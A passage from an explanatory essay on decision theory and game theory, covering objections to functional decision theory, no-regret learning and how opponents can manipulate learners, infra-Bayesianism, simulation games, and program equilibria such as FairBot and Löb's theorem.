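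*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT's verdict in Bomb by assuming that the agent and the predictor run the same procedure. Another defence relies on the possibility, which Neal also raises, that the agent is the predictor's simulation. If the predictor simulates the agent reading the note, an agent who would go left reads it in every simulation but almost never in reality. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, objects that the simulation need not be conscious, so a conscious agent can know that it is the original. One reader replies that if this knowledge affects the agent's choice, the simulation predicts that choice poorly.

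Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on who is being compared. Among people whom a blackmailer has already approached, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the blackmail they never face.

Even on that broader count, FDT can do badly. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make his life miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal reasoner in his place. The problem arises because FDT evaluates a procedure wherever anyone has used it, instead of evaluating only the agent's own dispositions.

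Schwarz suggests that a causal reasoner can also get the benefits of refusing blackmail if it has enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in. It will then refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. Such a reasoner resembles Ellsberg's second kind of madman, whose odd preferences make him perfectly predictable. This approach handles most of the blackmail and cooperation problems that people face, though the reasoner would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

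Some of this dispute is about what a decision theory is for. An engineer choosing how to build an agent has to compare whole policies, averaging the rare disaster with the other outcomes. Bentham's Bulldog grants that something like FDT may describe useful dispositions but denies that it describes which acts are rational. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations but presents them as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, quotes a correspondent who suggests that people's decision theories are fine and that people only formalise problems with good predictors incorrectly.

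### When do two things run the same procedure?

MacAskill raises a less dramatic but possibly more serious objection, which is that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process is running. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign land, shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and vice versa. If the sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people in that land use the sign the other way round, both calculators run the same algorithm. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure, and FDT gives no definite advice.

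Schwarz adds that an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. If the procedure outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336, and anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that matematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This answer helps an agent that has not yet worked out what it will choose, but not one that already knows. Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT still needs a full theory of such suppositions and of similarity between algorithms. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a later version of their paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, though according to Bentham's Bulldog, Levinstein does not himself adopt FDT.

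Pragmatic FDT, a variant from 2026, tries to do without a general answer. The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out what causal decision theory recommends and how much it can expect from that.
2. It searches for correspondences between its own decision process and other parts of the world, such as a predictor's simulation.
3. For each correspondence, it finds the best rule to follow, assuming that the other process follows the matching rule if the correspondence is real and that the causal analysis is right if it is not. It weights the two cases by their probabilities.
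4. It adopts the best of these rules if that beats the causal option, and otherwise takes the causal option.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a probability p that the predictor has modelled its choice, and that the opaque box is empty otherwise. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of $1,000,000p, while taking both boxes yields $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box if p is above 0.1%.

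On this approach, MacAskill's calculators correspond once one relabels the signs, and no further question needs settling. An agent can look for correspondences as engineers check whether two programs do the same job, by comparing code, testing many inputs and looking for a case where the outputs differ. It can also study a predictor's record, ideally with randomised trials to rule out a chance correlation. MacAskill worries that the American economy might happen to match an agent's algorithm under some interpretation. Under pragmatic FDT, an agent ignores such a link unless it can find, check and gain from it.

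The same approach offers an answer to MacAskill's complaint about sudden switches. If a predictor goes by nationality alone, much as in Neal's town of settlers, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor then becomes more sophisticated in small steps until it fully simulates each person, at some point FDT switches to recommending one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

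Pragmatic FDT accepts the switch and adds another. The agent takes both boxes against the nationality predictor, since nothing it decides will change where it comes from. It usually also takes both against a shrewd human judge of character, but it takes only one against a full simulator. If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both in reality.

The switch is less alarming if it depends on the agent's confidence. In the example above, the two choices are equally good when p is 0.1%, so an agent that chooses wrongly when p is very close to that value loses almost nothing. MacAskill's objection still counts against the original FDT, where an agent certain of all the physical facts could go from no link to a complete one in one small step.

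He also thinks the switch undermines the reason for wanting FDT. People who favour taking one box seldom ask how the predictor works, but under FDT they would take both boxes against most predictors they could actually meet, because those predictors rely on an agent's background, past behaviour or known liking for the colour green. Pragmatic FDT makes this narrowness explicit, because an agent that finds no usable link reasons causally. It is also vulnerable to a predictor that rewards agents for choosing what their procedure ranks second best.

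## The worst-case view, on which one prepares for opponents one cannot predict

The policy view suits an agent that knows who is predicting it and roughly how well, but many agents know much less. A firm that bids for advertising space thousands of times a day may not know who its rivals are, what they want, or whether the auctioneer adjusts the rules in response to its bids. On the worst-case view, such an agent should look for the strategy with the best guarantee, whatever the others do.

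Von Neumann's mixed strategies offer worst-case guarantees, but they don't exploit weak opponents. An agent that plays many rounds can often do better by learning, and a worst-case analysis of such an agent requires a measure of how well it has learned.

### Regret

The usual measure is regret, which is how much less a learner earned than the best single action would have earned over the same rounds:

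Regret = max over a of [sum over t of u(a, t)] − sum over t of u(a(t), t)

Here u(a, t) is the payoff action a would have given in round t, and a(t) is the action the learner took. If a commuter saved 300 minutes over a year by choosing a road each day, and would have saved 340 by always taking the motorway, the commuter's regret is 40 minutes. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews algorithms whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero on every sequence of payoffs. Computer scientists call these no-regret algorithms, although their total regret usually keeps growing slowly.

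Regret is measured with the other players' moves held fixed, which can make a bad strategy look good. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One player always copies the other's previous move. If the other player always defects, they have no regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move their partner made. But always cooperating would have earned them 3 a round instead of about 1.

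### Why the learner has to randomise

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions by a deterministic rule. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the learner's action in each round and assign it a loss of 1 and the other action a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The two actions' total losses also add up to T, because exactly one action has a loss of 1 in each round, so the better action lost at most T/2. The learner's regret, which is its loss minus the better action's loss, is therefore at least T/2, whatever deterministic rule it uses.

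A natural rule that fails in this way is to pick whichever action has scored the most points so far. If action B starts half a point ahead of action A, and the two then take turns scoring 1 point, beginning with A, the learner always picks the action that scores nothing that round.

### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is a simple learning algorithm that uses private randomness. It works as follows for N actions whose losses lie between 0 and 1:

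1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, find out what each action would have lost, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss). The number η is the learning rate.
4. Return to step 2.

The proof that this works follows the total weight of all the actions. If the learner's average loss in a round is ℓ, the update multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds in which the learner expects to lose L altogether, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But the total must be at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is e^(−ηB) if that action lost B. Putting these together and taking logarithms gives:

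L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives an expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024, so a loss of 1 cuts an action's weight by about 2.3%. The regret bound is then about 59, or 0.006 a round, compared with at least 0.5 a round for a deterministic learner in the worst case. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and sees the probabilities before each round, as long as it cannot see the draw.

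Suppose the striker uses Hedge for 10,000 penalties and always sees which way the goalkeeper dived. Whatever mix of dives the goalkeeper uses, either always shooting left or always shooting right would have scored at least 62% of the time, so the striker can expect to score at least 61.4% of the time, slightly less than the safe mix guarantees. If the goalkeeper always dives left, the striker can expect to score at least 79.4% of the time, close to the 80% available from always shooting right.

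Many learners see only the payoff of the action they took. A shop that charges $10 doesn't find out how many customers would have paid $12. Hartline describes a standard solution, in which the learner occasionally tries every action and divides each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action. If an action has a payoff of 0.5 and a 10% chance of being chosen, the learner records 5 when it takes the action and 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.5. Regret is higher than it would be if the learner saw every action's payoff. Hartline quotes a regret bound of 2.63√(TN ln N) for N actions and T rounds, which is about 310 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

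### How to manipulate a learner

The main objection to this approach is that a learner with a known algorithm is predictable. Its opponent can work out how any series of moves would change the learner's probabilities of choosing each action, even though it cannot foresee each random draw, and can choose its own moves accordingly.

The harm is limited in zero-sum games, where a no-regret learner averages close to the value of the game or better. For other games, *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the opponent can always secure close to its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a mixed strategy. It only has to repeat that strategy until the learner settles on the best response. In the number game, for instance, an opponent who writes 9 every round will lead Hedge to write 1.

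The opponent can also earn more than its Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour at the right time. Hartline's Theorem 6.1 uses a game from Deng and colleagues to show how. The opponent's payoff comes first, and I have set a small bonus in the top left cell at 0.1:

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent: Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent: Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

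The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Down will play Mid. If the opponent commits to Up with probability p, the learner's best response is Mid when p is below 1/2, Right when p is between 1/2 and about 0.91, and Left above that. The opponent gets −2 from Mid, 2 − 4p from Right (at most 0 in that range), and 0 from Left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

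Now suppose the opponent plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000. The learner's records of what each action would have earned change like this:

| Rounds so far | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (all Up) | 500 | −5,000 | 0 |
| 5,500 (500 of Down) | 0 | −4,500 | 0 |
| 10,000 (5,000 of Down) | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that follows these totals plays Left for the first 5,500 rounds, when the opponent earns nothing, and Right for the remaining 4,500, when the opponent earns 2 a round. Mid would be the best reply throughout the second half, but the learner never plays it because it did so badly in the first half. The opponent earns about 9,000 in total, or 0.9 a round. Against Hedge, which shifts between actions gradually, the opponent earns roughly 7,850 at the learning rate suited to these payoffs.

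The trick works on any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Hedge and many other popular algorithms are mean-based. The same schedule works against all such learners, so the opponent doesn't need to know the learner's random draws or the details of its algorithm.

The learner earns 500 in the first half, loses 500 before switching to Right, and then gets 0 a round, for a total of 0. No single action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Always playing Right would have guaranteed the same total, so the learner is not exploited in the strict sense, but the opponent has kept it from gains it could have made. More generally, if one of a learner's actions always yields 0, its expected total loss cannot exceed its regret bound.

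### Swap regret

Low swap regret closes this gap. Swap regret is how much a learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for each action separately:

Swap regret = max over f of [sum over t of (u(f(a(t)), t) − u(a(t), t))]

The function f replaces each action with another or leaves it unchanged. In the example above, the learner would have earned 4,500 more if it had played Mid every time it actually played Right, so its swap regret is 4,500 although its ordinary regret is zero.

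Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that keeps a learner's swap regret low by running a separate copy of Hedge for each action. Each copy proposes probabilities for all the actions. The learner chooses its own probabilities so that picking a copy with those probabilities and following its proposal would produce the same probabilities again. If copy A proposes A 80% of the time and copy B proposes A 40% of the time, the learner plays A two thirds of the time, since 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40% = 2/3. After the round, each copy's update is weighted by the probability the learner gave to that copy's action.

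Against the Up-then-Down schedule, such a learner also moves from Left to Right. But the copy responsible for Right has little data from the first half and soon registers that Mid yields 1 more in the rounds where the learner plays Right. The learner then switches to Mid, and the opponent gets −2.

Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average much more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent played Up some fraction p of the time. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mix. The opponent therefore did about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to the mix and the learner had responded with Right, and by definition no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same bound holds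 for the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid, so it holds for the average over all rounds.

The example needs three actions because with only two, low regret implies low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary in general, because against any learning algorithm without it, an opponent can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value in some game.

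The protection can be slow to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner earns 0.01 more from one action than from the other, while the opponent earns 1 if the learner chooses the worse action and 0 otherwise. The opponent can therefore get 1 every round even when the learner's average swap regret is 0.01. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound Hartline reports takes about 55,000 rounds to fall to 0.01.

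Even a perfect no-swap-regret learner is still a follower, and in the number game it accepts $1 just as Hedge does. To do better, a learner has to influence what its opponent wants to do, which it can do by committing to an algorithm. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, study a learner that announces its algorithm to an opponent with unknown payoffs. If the learner requires low regret, it can efficiently find the algorithm that earns it the most on average. This algorithm in effect offers each type of opponent a deal and falls back on low swap regret if the opponent breaks it. They also give an efficient algorithm for a learner that drops the low-regret requirement and maximizes its payoff against the worst type of opponent.

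### What the opponent needs to know

The best plan for manipulating a learner can be hard for an opponent to find. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always get close to the best possible result against Hedge. The shortfall per round does not shrink in longer games. They show that an efficient method would also give good solutions to a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend the result to mean-based learners generally in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, even if the opponent can use mixed strategies. In zero-sum games, however, playing the best response to the learner's current probabilities is nearly optimal.

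This is weak protection for the learner. The proofs concern games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and they rule out only a method that finds a near-optimal manipulation in every such game. An opponent may be satisfied with a manipulation that is merely profitable, which can be simple, as the schedule above needed only one switch.

A learner can protect itself further by keeping its payoffs secret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever strategy an opponent uses to find out which game it is in, some no-regret learner can hold the opponent well below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. To be sure of getting close to that value, the opponent therefore needs to know something about the learner's payoffs or algorithm. The paper shows that steering becomes possible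 if, for example, the learner has two actions and always shifts its mix toward the one with the higher payoff.

Against some no-regret learners, the number of rounds an opponent needs to find a nearly optimal commitment grows exponentially with the size of the game. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, show that an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number in a large set of games. They also prove that an opponent relying on predicted payoffs of unknown quality cannot, in general, guarantee itself both a near-Stackelberg result if the prediction is good and low regret if it is bad.

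A buyer's learning algorithm can also reveal private information. In *Robust Learning with Private Information*, Okumura (2026) considers a buyer whose private valuation never changes. Suppose it is equally likely to be $6 or $10. A seller who had to fix one price would charge just under $6, giving a $10 buyer a surplus of about $4 a round. An adaptive seller can instead charge $8 for 500 rounds and watch whether the buyer's algorithm learns to buy. If it does, the seller charges $9.90 from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, a $10 buyer who always buys gets a total surplus of $1,950, or about 20 cents a round.

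Okumura proves that this can happen to every no-regret algorithm, including those with low swap regret. The result is consistent with the theorem of Deng and colleagues, because the Stackelberg value of a seller who knows the valuation already includes almost all of the buyer's gains. Okumura's remedy is an algorithm that first explores without using the valuation, then tests whether the seller's behaviour stays stable. If the seller seems to be adapting, the algorithm stops buying for good. A seller who knows this does better to behave as if its policy were fixed, so the buyer keeps its valuation secret by predictably threatening to stop buying.

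### Several learners, and learners on a budget

The protection that low swap regret provides depends on there being only one learner. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give an example in which two learners each use the Blum–Mansour method. Each learner wins a point for matching the opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent wins a point when the two learners disagree.

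If the opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither choice ever gets far ahead, so both learners stay close to 50:50. They draw independently, so they disagree in about half the rounds. If the opponent flips a fair coin instead, one choice will get ahead by chance, both learners will lean toward the same choice, and they will disagree less often. Any other fixed mix also makes them disagree less often. The opponent therefore gains by following a pattern, even though each learner has low swap regret. The advantage is small in this example, but it does not disappear in longer games. The proof guarantees only about a hundred-thousandth of a point per round, and a rough calculation suggests that alternating beats a fair coin by a little over 0.01.

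Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that protect all the learners together. These algorithms require the learners to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient alternative exists for games in general. Having several learners can also hurt the opponent. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the opponent gets less than its Stackelberg value.

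Minimising full swap regret can be intractable in games with several stages or hidden information, but *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) notes that efficient algorithms exist for a related measure called profile swap regret. Collina and colleagues report that keeping this measure low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in a broad class of two-player games.

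A learner with a limited budget may be unable to guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose it can afford 5,000 purchases in 10,000 rounds. Each purchase is worth 0.5 in the first half, and in the second half either all are worth 1 or all are worth nothing. If the learner makes x purchases early and good offers follow, it ends up 0.5x behind the rule "buy only what is worth 1". If nothing of value follows, it ends up 0.5(5,000 − x) behind the rule "buy anything of value". The worst-case regret is smallest at x = 2,500, where it is 1,250 in either case, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the budget does too.

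Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, show that a learner can still avoid manipulation. Their algorithm forecasts the opponent's play, checks its forecasts separately for each kind of response it makes, and plays the best response its budget allows. No opponent can average much more against it than the Stackelberg value adjusted for budgets. The learner also has low regret during any long stretch in which the opponent sticks to one mixed strategy. In ordinary games, low swap regret provides both low regret and protection from manipulation, but with budgets the two no longer come together.

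### Planning for a set of probabilities

Regret measures performance after the fact and over many rounds. An agent facing a single decision needs another way to prepare for the worst. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that an agent who cannot settle on one probability distribution should consider a whole set of them and choose the action with the best worst case:

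max over a of [min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]]

C is the set of distributions that the agent takes seriously, and E_P is the average under P, one of those distributions. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome of each action.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule explains a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist behind the madman theory, described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies the reverse. The rule fits both because it compares the worst-case chances of winning, which are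 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first choice, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow" in the second.

Randomising can also help such an agent. Betting on black or on yellow has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives the agent a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains. The coin protects the agent from its ignorance of the urn's contents much as it protects the Mismatcher from a clever opponent.

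Critics object that the rule is too cautious, and how cautious it is depends on C. Suppose a bet wins $100 or loses $1. An agent that cannot rule out a zero chance of winning will refuse the bet, while one that is sure the chance is at least 2% will accept, because it expects to gain at least $1.02. C also determines what the agent does when a predictor offers it a bet, as in the Adversarial Offer puzzle.

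A more technical problem arises when the agent learns something. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and the agent wins a prize if it is yellow. If not, the agent can bet on red or black for the same prize. In advance, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, compared with 1/3 for red. The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its set in the usual way. The worst-case chance is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

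### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to extend maxmin choice to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and assigns each a probability. Its guarantees generally assume that one of the descriptions is true, which is unrealistic if the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set.

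The theory fixes the problem with Ellsberg's urn by changing how the agent updates. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it does not rescale each distribution separately. It keeps the original probabilities of red and black, and adds a constant for what it would have won had the ball been yellow. If the urn holds b black balls, the two bets are worth:

Black: b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3

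Red: 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which is at least 1/3

The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned. Under this rule, as under the updateless theories on the policy view, the agent keeps track of situations that it now knows it is not in.

Infra-Bayesianism can also handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one world where the predictor expected it to take one box and another where the predictor expected it to take both. Kosoy and Appel add the fiction that the agent gets an infinite reward if it proves the predictor wrong. A world with a false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent evaluates each choice as if the predictor had foreseen it. Taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

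Such an agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold. If one of them is true, the aim is for the agent's average payoff to eventually be at least as good as the best it can guarantee under that hypothesis. It may do no better than that, even if whatever the hypothesis does not specify turns out to be favorable.

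## Does it help both sides when one can simulate or read the other?

Whether an agent gains from being transparent depends on the game and on what the other side can see. A borrower who can show that it will repay gets a loan, for example, but a learner is harder to steer when it hides its payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues study this with a simulation game between Alice and Bob. Bob chooses a robot to act for him. Alice can either pick her action directly or give up a fixed amount of her payoff to simulate the robot first, then make the best response to what she learns. If two responses are equally good for her, she picks the one Bob prefers. The robot behaves the same way whether or not she has simulated it.

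In their main example, the robot asks Alice to lend $100,000 to a venture that will make a profit of $40,000. The robot can split the profit with her or steal the money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better by betraying Alice whenever she trusts him, so she walks out and both get nothing.

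### When Alice learns the exact action

Suppose Alice can simulate Bob, the robot, to learn what he will do, but simulating lowers her payoff by 2. Ideally, Alice would always simulate and Bob would always cooperate, giving them payoffs of 18 and 20. But if Bob always cooperated, Alice could gain 2 by trusting him without simulating, and then Bob would want to betray her.

In equilibrium, both of them mix. If Bob sends a treacherous robot with probability d, Alice's average payoffs are:

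Trust blindly: 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d

Simulate: 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d

Alice does equally well by trusting blindly or simulating when Bob betrays her 2% of the time. Bob gets 20 by cooperating, while betrayal gets him 100 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so he does equally well either way when she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. At these rates, Alice averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20, both much more than they get when she walks out.

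Alice simulates Bob 80% of the time whether simulation costs 2 or 10, because that rate keeps him indifferent between cooperating and betraying her, and the cost doesn't affect his payoffs. At a cost of 10, Bob betrays her 10% of the time and her average payoff falls to 8. If the cost is above about 16.7, she would rather walk out.

The old equilibrium also remains, because if Alice is sure that Bob will betray her, she has no reason to spend resources on a simulation that will only confirm it.

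### When Alice learns only the odds

Suppose that the robot uses private randomness, so simulation reveals only its probability of cooperating, q. Trusting it is worth 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 to Alice, which is at least zero when q is at least 5/6. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will therefore trust any robot that meets this threshold.

When Alice trusts Bob's robot, Bob averages 100 − 80q, where q is the probability that the robot cooperates. He averages 20 if it always cooperates and 33.3 if it cooperates five times in six. He gains from lowering q to 5/6 whether Alice simulates the robot or trusts it blindly, so he never sends one that cooperates more often than that.

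But trusting a 5/6 robot gains Alice nothing on average, and she has paid 2 to simulate it. The robot would have to cooperate 85% of the time for her to recover that cost. Bob has no reason to send one that reliable, because Alice has already spent the money by the time she decides whether to trust it. Alice foresees this and doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to send anything but a traitor, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

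Bob would profit if Alice observed his strategy, but his advantage is so large that she has no reason to. Like a Stackelberg leader, he can set the odds of his actions so that he keeps all the gains.

The collapse also depends on Alice accepting any robot worth trusting once she has paid to simulate it. Suppose she could commit to simulating every robot and refusing any that cooperates less than 95% of the time. Bob would then send a 95% robot, and the average payoffs would be 12 for Alice and 24 for Bob. Alice can't make this commitment in the model, because she would lose by turning away a 90% robot. On the policy view, she should turn it away even without a commitment, as long as Bob can predict that she will.

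### Partial trust

Cooperation returns if Alice has a more cautious way to invest. For instance, she might secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. This lowers the profit and limits what the robot can steal:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

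The robot cannot tell full trust from partial trust. Partial trust is worth 35q − 25 to Alice, so she prefers full trust only if q is above 15/17, or about 88.2%. If Bob lets cooperation fall just below that level, a simulating Alice switches to partial trust and his average drops from 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore sets q at 15/17, where trusting the robot is worth 5.9 to Alice, well above the cost of simulation.

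If Bob always sent this robot, Alice would know its odds without simulating it. In equilibrium, he sends it 92% of the time and sends a robot that always betrays her the other 8%. An 8% chance of losing 25 gives Alice an expected loss of 2, which is exactly what she would give up to run the simulation and detect the betrayal. She simulates 9 times in 29 and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

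Partial trust helps here because it has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. It risks 25 to gain 10, while full trust risks 100 to gain 20. Lending half the money on the original terms would not help. It would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust, so Alice would have no reason to switch to it until q fell to 5/6, where both options are worth nothing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in a class of partial-trust games, provided that some cautious option has a better ratio than full trust and that Bob gains enough from full cooperation.

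### Where simulation helps and where it backfires

An earlier paper by Kovařík and colleagues considers games in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if Bob could commit to one definite action. It proves that letting Alice simulate Bob and see his exact action always gives such games an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without simulation. The result requires that simulating reduce Alice's payoff by a small enough amount, and it excludes games with certain ties in her payoffs.

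Simulation that reveals only the odds of each action is much less dependable. It cannot create an equilibrium better for both players if the robot sees Alice's move before acting. In the partial-trust game, such a robot could always betray partial trust and cooperate with full trust five times in six. Partial trust would then be useless to Alice, and simulating the robot would again not be worth paying for.

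Simulation can help both players when they have to agree on a venture as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a favourite venture, and both lose out if they pick different ones. Under suitable payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which Bob usually picks Alice's favourite but occasionally picks his own, and Alice sometimes simulates him to find out which he will pick. Learning this gives her a reason to pay for the simulation, even though Bob always sets the odds of betrayal in his own favour.

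In zero-sum games, exact simulation can help only the simulator. For example, a goalkeeper who could pay to learn where the next penalty was going would never be worse off for having that option, and the striker would never benefit from it.

The ability to simulate can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free. In this game, Alice's payoff again comes first:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
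| **Alice: Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice: Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation he plays Left, she plays Down, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. If Bob is sure that Alice will simulate him before she moves, he plays Right, because she will then answer with Up, which gives him 2 and her only 1. She is in the same position as the program that simulates a human in the number game and ends up with a dollar.

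Exact simulation can harm both sides when one of them needs a secret. Suppose Alice and Bob can start a business together that earns each of them 100. Bob keeps his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. Alice has one chance in 456,976 of guessing it and will go to jail if she guesses wrong, so she doesn't try and the business succeeds. If she can simulate Bob's choice of password, she will steal his money. Bob foresees this and refuses to join, so neither of them earns the 100. If the simulation revealed only the odds, Alice would learn only that every password was equally likely, and Bob's money would be safe.

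Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct games in which revealing the odds helps both players but revealing the exact action does not. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether simulating the odds helps in an arbitrary game, so there is probably no quick general test. Someone designing a marketplace for AI agents would have to analyse the particular game.

These results assume that the robot Alice examines is the one she will deal with. Bob might show her false code or replace the robot afterwards.

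### Programs that read each other

In a simulation game, only Alice can examine the other player. In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

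Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma if players submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose again that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who cannot see the other's code does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But a program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

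CliqueBot is also brittle. It defects against a copy of itself with one extra space, or against a program that behaves identically but is written in another language. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on every character of the program in advance.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so arithmetic can express statements about what a program does or what is provable.

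FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it if arithmetic proves only true statements. It defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on what the other can prove, and so on forever. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if one can prove in arithmetic that "if P is provable, then P is true", then one can prove P.

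The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P."

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L says.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe, so "L is provable" is provable too.
3. Together, these give a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
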